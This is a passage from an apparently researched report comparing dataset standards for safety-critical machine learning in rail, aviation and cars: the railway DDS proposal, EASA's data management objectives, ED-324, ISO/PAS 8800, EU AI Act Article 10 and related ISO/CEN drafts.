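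Cappi, Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial solution for their runway detector. Experts list the features the model should need, such as the shape and markings of the runway, and those that should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding land. After training, engineers could use explanation methods, which estimate what in an image led to the model's answer. If the colour of the land influenced the answer, the engineers would change the training data or retrain the model. This is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned something unsafe, but the engineers would have to repeat it after every retraining because it tests a trained model. Innocuity, which the proposal treats as a property of the dataset, therefore needs evidence from the finished model as well.

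### What the draft leaves unfinished

Cappi and colleagues call their document a work in progress and its recommendations partial, and they say representativeness in particular needs more investigation. They do not expect a well-built dataset to solve the problem alone, so they would add operating rules that limit where the system works and safeguards against using the model on data unlike those it was built for. A railway might, for example, forbid automatic signal reading in heavy snow and have the system hand control to a driver when the images look unfamiliar.

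The wider DEEL workgroup that produced the draft published *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) a few months after the DDS came out. The white paper also lists data quality and representativeness among the main challenges for certification.

The proposal also fails to vary its rules by assurance level. A camera that counts empty seats would have to meet the same 44 recommendations as one that reads signals at SIL 4, which is probably too strict for the seat counter and too lenient for the signal reader. For example, the rule on annotation quality calls for a check on a "statistically significant" sample. A graded standard could accept a small sample at SIL 1 and require independent labelling of every image at SIL 4. Grading is feasible, since Cappi, Cohen and colleagues report that the aviation draft ED-324 makes a similar distinction,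 under which developers of less critical applications may need to demonstrate only the quality of the test set.

The DDS also doesn't require developers to work out which errors are dangerous. EPSF gives a simplified example in which an obstacle detector classifies what it detects as people, animals, trees, rocks or smoke. The train brakes for the first four, but for smoke it speeds up to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. Mistaking a tree for a rock has no effect on safety, but mistaking a rock for smoke could cause a crash. The detector's dataset therefore needs many images of obstacles that look like smoke, and developers would not learn this from how often each kind of obstacle appears in operation.

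A later document for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills this gap. Its contents list a dataset safety analysis before the development of dataset requirements. A dedicated standard could add the same step without changing the rest of the three-document structure, because the results would become requirements in the DRS.

The most serious weakness is the lack of results. Picard and colleagues used the railway case to illustrate their method, but neither they nor Cappi and colleagues report how a real dataset performed against the DVP, or whether a model trained on a compliant dataset made fewer errors. The argument for the DDS therefore rests on engineering judgement and on the DDS's resemblance to established software practice. This argument is plausible, but it does not show that complying with the rules would be enough for SIL 4. Members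 of the workgroup came to doubt that it would be. In a 2022 summary of the railway case, Pagetti lists the finding that process-based development is insufficient, and proposes combining it with statistical guarantees about the model's performance.

### Later use of the draft

There is no sign that a standards body has adopted the DDS, although it may have influenced later work. Pagetti's slides list input to SOTIF and to the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee writing ED-324 among the outcomes of the workgroup's practical cases. They present the three documents as a result of the railway case, but do not specify what the committees received or kept. The documents' names were not yet settled, as the slides expand DVP as "Dataset Validation Protocol".

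The clearest example of later use is the runway study by Cappi, Cohen and colleagues. Two of its authors, Cappi and Gardes of SNCF, had worked on the DDS. The study cites the DDS as a set of guidelines for building datasets but takes its workflow and most of its definitions from ED-324. Its four data quality requirements are a suitable source, completeness, representativeness and accuracy.

The researchers usefully checked an existing dataset against these requirements. For example, their first image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. But they left for future work whether synthetic images were close enough to real ones. To check representativeness, they assumed that the test set accurately represented the ODD and compared the training set with it. This comparison would not have revealed a kind of runway missing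 from both sets. They also judged the distributions to be "comparable" from plots, without a numerical pass/fail limit. The study thus kept the general approach of the DDS but not the DVP's most valuable feature, a decision criterion fixed before anyone sees the data.

Two people who wrote a dedicated standard later worked within aviation's own draft ML standard. This suggests that the content of the DDS can be useful without a standard of its own. It does not prove that a separate document is unnecessary, since an aviation project has good reason to follow the aviation draft.

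Other French projects have developed similar ideas. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes a "data set specification" from the research programme Confiance.ai. The specification lists the attributes that the data must cover and includes rules for verification, so it combines parts of the DRS and the DVP. Thales took part in both projects, but that does not establish that one idea came from the other.

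The same caution applies to a recent rail project, described in Europe's Rail's *D7.4* (2026). SNCF and the German railway DB made recordings from operational trains between 2022 and 2024, and they chose the scenes deliberately. DB concentrated on conditions such as crowded platforms and night, while SNCF supplied sequences with raindrops on the lens and poor visibility. They also used quality indicators and validation routines for the labelled data. The DDS calls for this kind of planned collection, and the project shows that railways can organise it on a practical scale.

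EPSF, the authority that would assess a French signal reader, has not treated the DDS as settling how to demonstrate that training data represent the real conditions of use. In October 2023 it listed this as an open question and reported that French interoperability specifications and national rules contained no requirements on machine learning. EPSF had consulted members of the DEEL project, and its bibliography includes their white paper but not the DDS. A year later, EPSF staff raised the same question in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) and also asked how many tests would be statistically sufficient. EPSF states that it has no expertise in machine learning, so its omission of the DDS is not a judgment of the standard's quality. The omission does mean that a developer could not rely on the DDS as an accepted means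 of compliance.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since begun a document on datasets, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. It is meant for any AI technology, and its published scope does not mention the DDS or safety certification.

Turning general properties into measurable checks is still a problem even in sectors that have rules for datasets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues worked with ISO/PAS 8800 at the chip company Qualcomm. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), they found that almost a year after the specification was published, researchers had not sufficiently explored how to turn dataset safety properties into measurable limits, traceable requirements and verifiable evidence. They propose linking each safety requirement to a numerical indicator for the dataset and to evidence that the dataset meets the requirement.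 Picard and colleagues wanted something similar from the DRS and the DVP.

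## The view that each sector should write dataset rules into its machine-learning standard

The DDS covers every kind of ML system, so it has to leave the important numbers to each project. Committees in aviation and the car industry instead put dataset rules inside larger documents on developing ML systems, which also cover hazards and the rigour those hazards demand. The argument for this is that nobody can tell whether a data requirement is strict enough without knowing what the system does, what happens if it fails and how much evidence the authority expects.

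How accurate labels need to be, for example, can depend on the system that uses them. If annotators mark the edges of a runway in photographs taken from 3 km away, and each pixel covers 0.02°, an error of ten pixels shifts an edge by about 10 metres. This makes little difference to a system that only tells the pilots whether a runway is in view, but it could be dangerous in one that steers the aircraft between the edges, because many runways are only 45 metres wide.

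EASA also expects stricter data requirements at higher assurance levels. In its example, the test set for a highly critical application must share no data with the training set, but EASA might accept some shared data for a less critical one. A general dataset standard could also vary its requirements by level, but it would have to fit the different levels that aviation, rail and the car industry use.

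EASA and the aviation committee support the sector view more by how they write their documents than by arguing against a separate standard, but they do state the principle behind it. EASA wrote in its September 2026 conference paper that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. SAE International and EUROCAE told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that under their draft, ED-324, the safety effect of a failure determines both the development objectives and the evidence.

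### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually picture conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to its systems and then to code, and up the other side by testing each level against its requirements. EASA keeps this method for conventional parts but thinks it needs significant changes for parts that learn from data. It proposes learning assurance for these parts, which means planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on new data and in adverse conditions.

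EASA and the ED-324 committee both arrange this work as a W, made of two Vs side by side. In outline, the developers:

1. write requirements for the ML component, including its ODD and the quality of its data
2. collect, label and prepare the data
3. train the model and tune it with the validation set
4. measure the trained model's performance on the test set
5. convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour
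6. confirm that the datasets and tests were adequate, and verify the component against its requirements

The first four steps make up the first V, and the last two make up the second. The second V is necessary because developers train models on powerful computers that are unsuitable for an aircraft. The aircraft's computer may store each weight with fewer digits, for example, and the rounding could change the model's answer. Developers often repeat parts of the W. If the model performs badly in rain at step 4, they may have to return to step 2 for more images.

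Both documents also add a level, called the machine learning constituent, between a system and its individual items of software and hardware. A constituent consists of one or more ML models and the data processing they need, and engineers assess it as a unit. For example, a camera system might warn pilots of vehicles ahead while the aircraft is taxiing. Its constituent might include a program that shrinks the image, a neural network that finds vehicles and a program that ignores vehicles behind a fence. Testing the network alone would not reveal that shrinking the image blurs distant vehicles.

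Developers derive data requirements from what the machine-learning constituent must do. If the system must detect a vehicle at 150 metres, they can work out how many pixels the vehicle fills at that distance and specify training images to match. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, ED-324 then has a data management step that covers quality criteria, collection, preparation and the division into training, validation and test sets. A separate verification process checks that the datasets meet their requirements.

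Decisions about data can also affect the rest of the aircraft. Suppose the developers of the taxi camera cannot collect enough images of snow, so they exclude snow from the ODD. The pilots then get no warnings in snow, and the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety need to know this. EASA expects developers to document that they have passed on such requirements and determined their effect on safety. This is the best argument for the sector approach, because a dataset could comply with a separate standard even if the safety engineers didn't know that snow was excluded.

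That does not mean all the rules must be in one document. ED-324 leaves coding of the finished model to DO-178C and design of its hardware to DO-254. Aviation already connects separate documents by specifying what information must pass between them, and could connect a dataset standard the same way.

### EASA's data management objectives

EASA's Issue 02 contains eight data management objectives, numbered DM-01 to DM-08. They all depend on an earlier objective, DA-04, under which the developers write data quality requirements. According to EASA, these must cover at least:

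- relevance to the intended use
- the origin of the data, and traceability from there through every later operation
- the labelling process
- format, accuracy and resolution
- protection against corruption
- completeness and representativeness
- independence between the three datasets

EASA suggests starting with the list of qualities in DO-200B, so it has extended the older database standard much as a supplement would.

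Under DM-01, developers identify their data sources and collect data that match the ODD and the quality requirements. For the taxi camera, footage from the terminal roof might show plenty of vehicles but from the wrong height. EASA allows developers to fill gaps with rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of images, or with synthetic images.

Under DM-02, the developers write and review rules for the annotators, then ensure that the labels meet the quality requirements. For example, two annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to mark a baggage cart that is mostly hidden behind a truck unless the rules specify how much of the cart must be visible. In unsupervised learning, where the training program looks for patterns without being given correct answers, only the test set needs labels.

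The next three objectives cover data preparation. DM-03 requires developers to define the preparation operations they will use. DM-04 covers cleaning and reformatting, such as converting timestamps to a common format. DM-05 covers feature engineering, which means calculating more useful inputs from the raw data, such as speed from positions and times. Developers skip this step for many image-recognition networks because those networks learn useful features themselves.

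EASA wants developers to ensure that the data still meet the requirements after every change. If they shrink an image from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a vehicle in it shrinks from 20 pixels wide to 5. The smaller image may then fail a resolution requirement that the original met.

Under DM-06, developers divide the data into training, validation and test sets with the required independence. EASA prefers test sets of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the limits of safe flight.

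DM-07 requires developers to verify the data throughout this work. To check completeness, they can divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. One box for the taxi camera might hold images taken at night, in light rain, with a vehicle 100 to 150 metres away. To check representativeness, they can use a statistical method such as the chi-squared test, which compares the number of images in each category with the number expected. EASA tells developers to set the requirements for choosing a method before they choose it, so that they do not look for a justification afterwards. Picard and colleagues had the same aim when they insisted on writing the DVP before collecting data.

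A statistical test avoids the ambiguous 10% tolerance in the railway example, but its result depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose 20% of the images should show rain and 21% do. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a chi-squared test would pass a dataset of 1,000 images but fail one of 10,000, even though the discrepancy is the same and the larger dataset is probably more useful. Developers therefore still have to decide how large a difference matters for safety.

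DM-07 also covers errors, traceability and independence. Developers have to look for errors with many causes, including faulty sensors, careless cleaning and the use of a single data source. They must also be able to trace each dataset back to its source and reproduce every operation on it.

DM-08 is a final check, part of what EASA calls "verification of verification". The developers reconsider whether they defined the ODD correctly, whether all three datasets meet their requirements and whether the test set covers the whole ODD. They can finish this only after verifying the model on the aircraft's own hardware.

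These objectives are clearer than the DDS about when to make each check, but not about how much data is enough. DM-08 calls for the "necessary level" of completeness, and EASA accepts that in most cases the assessment will need extensive expert judgement. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving objectives such as those for the ODD. Rules written specifically for aviation have therefore not supplied the numbers that the DDS lacked, and each developer still has to propose them and persuade EASA to accept them.

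EASA also makes an exception for ready-made models from outside suppliers. Developers who use one need to apply the data management objectives only to their test set. They can take some evidence about training from the supplier's documents, but must fill the gaps if those documents are inadequate. EASA is willing to consider a component whose training data the aircraft developer never controlled, provided the other evidence is good enough. This weakens the case for requiring developers to control the training data in every approval.

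### What EASA's 2025 proposal would change

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA applies it to early projects through special conditions and other case-by-case agreements. EASA published the next step, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), on 10 November 2025. It describes the notice as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

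The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that it applies to both supervised and unsupervised learning, a wider scope than ED-324's. The regulatory affairs team at the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, describes the proposal's requirements as high-level and not tied to any particular technology.

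The eight data objectives will probably stay much the same in substance, because EASA wrote the concept paper as a basis for formal rules. Under the proposal, however, applicants would have to satisfy adopted specifications, instead of discussing with EASA, as they do now, how to apply guidance that may still change. Detailed methods, such as which statistical test to use, fit better in an accompanying means of compliance. ED-324 could fill this role, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about the draft is whether it will be ready in time to support the new rules.

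EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the rules it may amend, including those for air traffic management, aerodromes, pilots and aircraft certification. EASA is therefore writing common requirements first and adapting them to particular activities later, although an aerodrome and a flight computer have very different hazards. If general rules can serve such varied activities within aviation, the need to know a system's hazards doesn't rule out general rules for several industries, which weakens the strongest version of the sector argument.

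Neither step is complete. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In the latest published account of its progress, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet issued its responses or the second proposal.

The guidance is also changing. Its proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026.

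### Limits and timetable of ED-324

The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised offline learning, which excludes models that keep learning in service. Developers may not use it above DAL C, the level for "major" failures, such as one that greatly increases the pilots' workload. Failures at levels B and A could kill people, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for these two levels.

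The draft and EASA's guidance have the same ceiling for aircraft but not for air traffic systems, which use two other scales, AL and SWAL. Level 1 is the highest on both scales.

| | EASA, Issue 02 | SAE International and EUROCAE, Draft 7 of ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | Supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised | Supervised only |
| Learning while in service | Not accepted | Not covered |
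| Highest level for aircraft | DAL C | DAL C |
| Highest levels for air traffic systems | AL 4, SWAL 3 | AL 3, SWAL 2 |
| Human factors and information security | Included | Outside the scope |

A supplier could therefore develop air traffic software at SWAL 2 under ED-324 that EASA would not initially accept. EASA may revise its limits before the draft becomes final. But the mismatch shows that putting dataset rules in a sector's own standard doesn't guarantee agreement even within that sector.

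The work has been slow. SAE and EUROCAE formed their joint committee in 2019, but SAE's first ballot on the draft did not end until 7 April 2025. It produced about 1,800 comments, though this total does not show how many concerned data or how serious they were. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation in August 2025, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

The target date for publishing ED-324 has moved at least twice. EUROCAE first listed 31 December 2025, and the committee later told the FAA meeting that it was aiming for June 2026. Shortly before the group's meeting on 7 December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It did not expect reports with use cases and supporting information until June 2027. That may affect the standard's acceptance, because EASA wants it to reflect practice across multiple use cases. The FAA objects to the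 draft's emphasis on development processes. As of December 2026, aviation therefore has detailed proposals for dataset rules but no finished industry standard that a developer could use.

The railway signal reader is roughly equivalent to DAL A, so it would exceed this ceiling even if that comparison were wrong by one level. Aviation's rules do not bind railways, but the ceiling shows that the sector with the most detailed dataset rules does not yet accept them for a function this critical.

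Redundancy would not easily solve the problem. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because an independent one backs it up. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within an ML constituent, so two level C neural networks in the same constituent could not together support a level A function. A conventional backup outside the constituent might help, but it is hard to write conventional software that reads signals.

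### Dataset rules for road vehicles

The car industry already has a published document, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles from the first safety requirements to operation on the road and includes a clause on data. Its scope has no ceiling like the one in ED-324. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years.

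The data clause sets out a dataset lifecycle with seven stages. The developers of an emergency-braking camera might apply them as follows:

- Safety analysis: they look for gaps in the data that could cause an accident, such as too few images of children stepping out from behind parked cars.
- Requirements: they specify how many of these scenes the dataset needs, in what conditions and with what labels.
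- Design: they choose the sensors, sources and locations, and plan the labelling.
- Implementation: they collect, label and prepare the data.
- Verification: they check that the dataset meets its requirements.
- Validation: they check that the dataset suits the real task, for example that staged scenes with dummies resemble real streets closely enough.
- Maintenance: they update the dataset when roads, vehicles or sensors change.

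The clearest difference from aviation is that ISO/PAS 8800 has developers do a separate safety analysis of the dataset to find dangerous gaps, while EASA connects data to the safety assessment of the whole system. The separate analysis makes it harder to overlook a rare but dangerous scene, which might have almost no effect on an overall measure of representativeness.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the problem of vague requirements unsolved. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose a framework of numerical indicators and evidence to supply the missing detail. For example, the requirement to detect partly hidden children might lead to a dataset requirement for 2,000 separate encounters, a third of them at night (these figures are invented). The indicators would be the number of encounters and the share at night, and the evidence would be an automated count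 and a manual check of a sample.

They divide the usual requirements for car datasets into two groups. Annotation requirements include the minimum number of unique objects and whether labels must mark partly hidden objects. Environment requirements include the country, weather, lighting and type of road. Counting unique objects serves the same purpose as counting separate approaches to a railway signal. The engineers also treat collection as a planning problem, in which a company looks for the routes that fill the gaps in its dataset with the least driving.

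Their study also shows how differently car companies collect data. Many use a "data flywheel", in which they find mistakes made by models in use, have the images relabelled, retrain the model and install the new version. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. Waymo uses another model to find poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous operation.

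A data flywheel can still use offline learning, because the installed model stays fixed between updates. An aviation developer could therefore use one in principle, but would have to reassess the evidence before each new model entered service. Few aviation companies could collect as much data, so the industry relies more on planned collection and synthetic images.

Even billions of miles of driving do not guarantee a complete dataset, because the flywheel returns only the mistakes that a driver, a monitoring program or an engineer notices. If a camera misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nothing happens and the image may never reach the annotators. The planned safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 is valuable because it lets developers look for such gaps without waiting for an error.

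A general rule about labels would be hard to apply to some newer driving systems. Abbaspour and colleagues describe end-to-end systems that turn sensor data into a planned path, sometimes without a separate object-recognition task. The correct answer for an image is then a safe path, and several paths may be safe. A standard written for labels such as "pedestrian" or "red signal" would not cover how to check these answers. This supports the claim that dataset requirements depend on the system's function.

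The framework remains a proposal from engineers at one company. A carmaker could follow ISO/PAS 8800 without adopting their indicators, and two carmakers could choose different thresholds for the same hazard.

### How much the two sectors differ

A comparison by lifecycle stage shows considerable overlap. The aviation column uses EASA's objectives because ED-324 is unfinished.

| Stage | Aviation, from EASA | Road vehicles, from ISO/PAS 8800 and Abbaspour and colleagues |
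|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Developers report data requirements that may affect the system's safety assessment | Developers analyse the dataset for gaps that could cause harm |
| Requirements | Data quality requirements for each parameter of the ODD | Dataset requirements with numerical indicators |
| Collection | Sources that match the ODD, with synthetic data where necessary | Planned routes, data from vehicles in use and synthetic data |
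| Labelling | Manual or automated, under written rules | Largely automated, with automated and human quality checks |
| Preparation | Documented operations that keep the data within requirements | Cleaning and automated selection of useful scenes |
| Division | Independent training, validation and test sets | Training and test sets, often with another set for choosing the model |
| Verification | Throughout the process, with a final check after tests on the aircraft's hardware | Verification against requirements and validation for the real task |
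| Changes in service | Monitoring of recorded data, with control of new versions | Dataset maintenance, with relabelling and retraining after errors |

Most stages appear in both columns, which supports the objection that separate committees are doing the same work. Both committees must decide how to document labels, trace data and keep training and test sets apart. A supplier that makes cameras for cars and aircraft may have to produce two sets of documents for very similar checks.

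The sectors also use different terms and scales for the same ideas. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the highest, whereas the highest level in aviation is A. A supplier who described a dataset as suitable for "level A" would be telling a carmaker that it suits the lowest level and an aircraft manufacturer that it suits the highest. A shared vocabulary would remove this confusion without requiring identical rules.

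There is less evidence that the duplication is costly. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a lack of agreement between aviation authorities would dramatically increase costs and might prevent the use of ML altogether. An aircraft manufacturer may need both EASA and the FAA to approve the same product, but few products need approval as both an aircraft and a car. The warning therefore supports an international aviation standard such as ED-324, not one standard across industries.

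Supporters of sector rules can also reply that hazards differ between sectors. A car can often brake when its camera fails, while an aircraft on final approach cannot stop. Developers may therefore need different amounts of data about the moments before a failure and the conditions in which a person takes over. These differences justify different safety analyses, thresholds and levels of independence, but they do not explain why the two industries would need different rules for recording who changed a label.

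The authorities also differ. EASA approves an aircraft design before it enters service. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while European authorities approve new types of car. Each of these authorities would have to accept a cross-sector dataset standard, and each could add conditions or refuse. The sector committees have an advantage because the authorities already take part in some of them, as EASA and the FAA do in the work on ED-324.

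Sectors that write separate standards can still borrow ideas from each other. The ED-324 committee drew on the DEEL white paper, which covers aerospace, rail and cars. It also used UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring ML in autonomous systems. However, each committee may adapt the same ideas differently, and their standards may be published years apart.

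A more serious weakness of the sector approach is that it requires every sector to have an ML standard. Rail has none, and EN 50716 advises against using ML. Railway engineers would have to wait for their committee to change its position or borrow rules from an industry with different hazards. Picard and colleagues' proposal would at least let them start specifying and checking data before the other railway ML rules were ready.

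## The view that one dataset standard should serve all sectors

The case for a single dataset standard is that the work is similar in every sector. A carmaker must not split frames from the same drive between its training and test sets, and a railway must not split frames from the same approach to a signal. Annotators who draw boxes around pedestrians in street scenes can make the same mistakes with passengers on a platform, such as leaving out people half hidden by a pillar. Railways would probably gain most from a shared standard, because they have no ML standard of their own to which dataset rules could be added.

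Suppliers also work across sectors. Under a shared standard, a labelling firm with customers in cars, rail and medicine could train its staff on one set of rules and show every customer the same audit report. A program that searches for near-identical images works equally well on runways and X-rays. With separate standards, one committee may close a loophole that lets near-duplicates into the test set while the same loophole remains in other sectors' standards for years.

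The European Union has done the most to put this view into practice. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for a series of documents on AI to support the EU AI Act, which has an article on datasets. According to BSI, the British standards body, the request included the "governance and quality of data sets used to build AI systems", whatever the sector.

### What Article 10 requires

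The AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples that include safety components in transport infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. Article 10 of the Act contains the rules for high-risk systems' data.

Suppose a company makes a system that stops a surgical robot when a blood vessel lies in the path of its blade. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, sets out the article's wording. The company needs data management practices that deal with:

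- design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure
- the origin of the data and the way the company collected them
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation
- the availability, quantity and suitability of the data
- biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and measures against them
- gaps in the data, and ways to fill them

The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. If the company trained its vessel detector only on video from one hospital's cameras, it would have to consider whether the detector works with other hospitals' cameras.

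A developer may meet these criteria with a combination of datasets, such as one test set with conditions in the proportions found in operation and another for snow. If a system does not learn from data, the article applies only to the data used to test it.

Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer can't tell from it how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently" representative, or how many labelling errors are acceptable. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited one of these European standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless an authority shows otherwise (the "presumption of conformity").

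### Which products it covers, and when

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to those in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the standards were late. It also changed how the Act applies to some products.

| ML component | Effect of Article 10 | Date |
|---|---|---|
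| Safety component in the operation of road traffic (Annex III) | Applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a medical device or lift that needs independent assessment (Annex I, Section A) | Applies directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine (Annex I, Section B since July 2026) | The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a car, train or aircraft | The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the sector's own law | None set |

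Article 10 therefore does not apply directly to the railway signal reader, the taxi camera or the emergency-braking camera. For aviation, the 2026 regulation adds a duty to take the Act's requirements into account to seven more articles of the basic aviation law. Its preamble adds that the Commission must respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities. EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI are one result of this arrangement.

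The machinery sector has moved away from the general rules. Its law was in Section A until July 2026, when the EU transferred it to Section B to avoid overlapping requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of an AI safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under machinery law. EUROGIP stresses that the AI requirements will continue in another form, as the Commission must write them into the machinery law.

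Even where Article 10 applies directly, sector law can replace parts of it. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection, and may then limit the general requirements for those products. A company that has sold at least one unit of a design before the relevant date can also generally keep selling it without meeting these requirements until it makes a significant change to the design.

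### The draft European standard on datasets

CEN and CENELEC began work on a draft dataset standard, prEN 18284, on 5 September 2024. According to the German standards body DIN, it will contain guidance and requirements for creating and managing datasets, and metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology.

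Davenport, a University of Bath academic who leads the working group responsible for the draft, described the structure of the version of 25 June 2025:

- Clause 6 covers dataset governance, including planning and the link to a company's quality management system.
- Clause 7 covers raw data, including bias and "poisoned" data, which someone has planted to make a model misbehave.
- Clause 8 covers annotations, including bias and poisoning in the labels.
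- Clause 9 covers the release of a dataset.
- Clause 10 covers maintenance and retirement.
- Clause 11 covers the use of datasets in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of test data.

Davenport's slides do not define semantic independence. It presumably means that test items must show different content from training items, not just be separate files. That would rule out having near-identical frames, recorded during the same approach to a signal, in both sets.

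The draft covers more of a dataset's life than the DDS, whose recommendations end once developers have split the data. It also usefully separates raw data from annotations, which different people often produce and whose faults need different remedies. If the surgical company's video is sound but its annotators have confused veins with tendons, the company needs new labels but no new recordings.

The working group left out paragraph 5 of Article 10, which allowed developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The surgical company might want to know whether its system misses more vessels in patients of a particular ethnic origin, which it can't check without recording their origin. Among other conditions, the developer had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, and had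 to delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

Davenport gave two reasons for the omission. The paragraph was a conditional permission, so it required nothing of developers who did not use it. The committee also lacked the knowledge and earlier examples needed to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into something a company could check. The 2026 regulation moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems, but it kept the difficult phrases. The omission hardly matters for railway signals, but it leaves developers in medicine to decide alone when synthetic data would have been enough.

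The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is late. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 for the whole series, then extended it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, still listed prEN 18284 as under development in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and that the dataset standard was still in development.

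Outsiders can't easily tell how close the draft is to completion. All the ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness on 27 November 2026. The draft may also have changed a good deal since June 2025, when Davenport was still asking for more help with governance and the dataset lifecycle.

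### International standards on data quality

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already have a finished series on data for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. It has five main parts.

| Part | Subject | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | Defines terms and explains how the parts fit together |
| 2 | Data quality measures | Gives a model of data quality and ways to measure it |
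| 3 | Data quality management | Sets requirements for how an organisation maintains and improves data quality |
| 4 | Data quality process framework | Describes common ways of working, including the labelling of training data |
| 5 | Data quality governance framework | Helps an organisation's leadership direct and oversee the work |

Part 3 comes closest to a standard an auditor could use, because it contains requirements. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025), the draft European version, covers establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving data quality. Part 3 offers a reference process that each organisation can adapt, but it prescribes no detailed process, methods or metrics. So one company might check every label and another only one in a hundred, and both could satisfy an auditor that they had a managed process.

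Part 4 has a similarly wide scope. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes itself as suitable for organisations of any type, size or nature. This helps a labelling firm with customers in several industries, but a document that suits both a supermarket and a maker of train controls can't assume that either has done a hazard analysis.

ISO/IEC 8183, published in 2023, is a framework for the data lifecycle. It lists the stages data pass through, from the first idea for a system to decommissioning, and identifies actions for each. A project team could use it as a checklist, for example to make sure somebody is responsible for retiring old data, but it doesn't help the team decide whether the data are good enough.

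Two other general documents start from safety. One is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly. The series was still under development in July 2026. It covers whole systems, so data are only one of its subjects. As a technical specification, it also has a lower status than a full international standard.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's voluntary Data Safety Guidance covers data of every kind, from maps to maintenance records. Its users identify how faults in the data could cause harm, then assign a data safety assurance level from 0 to 4, with more demanding techniques at higher levels. A canteen's stock list might need no special treatment, while a table of drug doses would need strong protection against wrong figures.

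### Measurements without a pass mark

None of the finished documents tells a developer how good a safety-critical dataset must be, partly because a measurement often means little without knowledge of the system. Suppose an automated check finds that 99.5% of 10,000 signal images have a label. With that same score, the 50 unlabelled images might be a random selection, which the developer can delete with almost no loss, or they might be all the pictures of red signals in fog, which the annotators could not make out.

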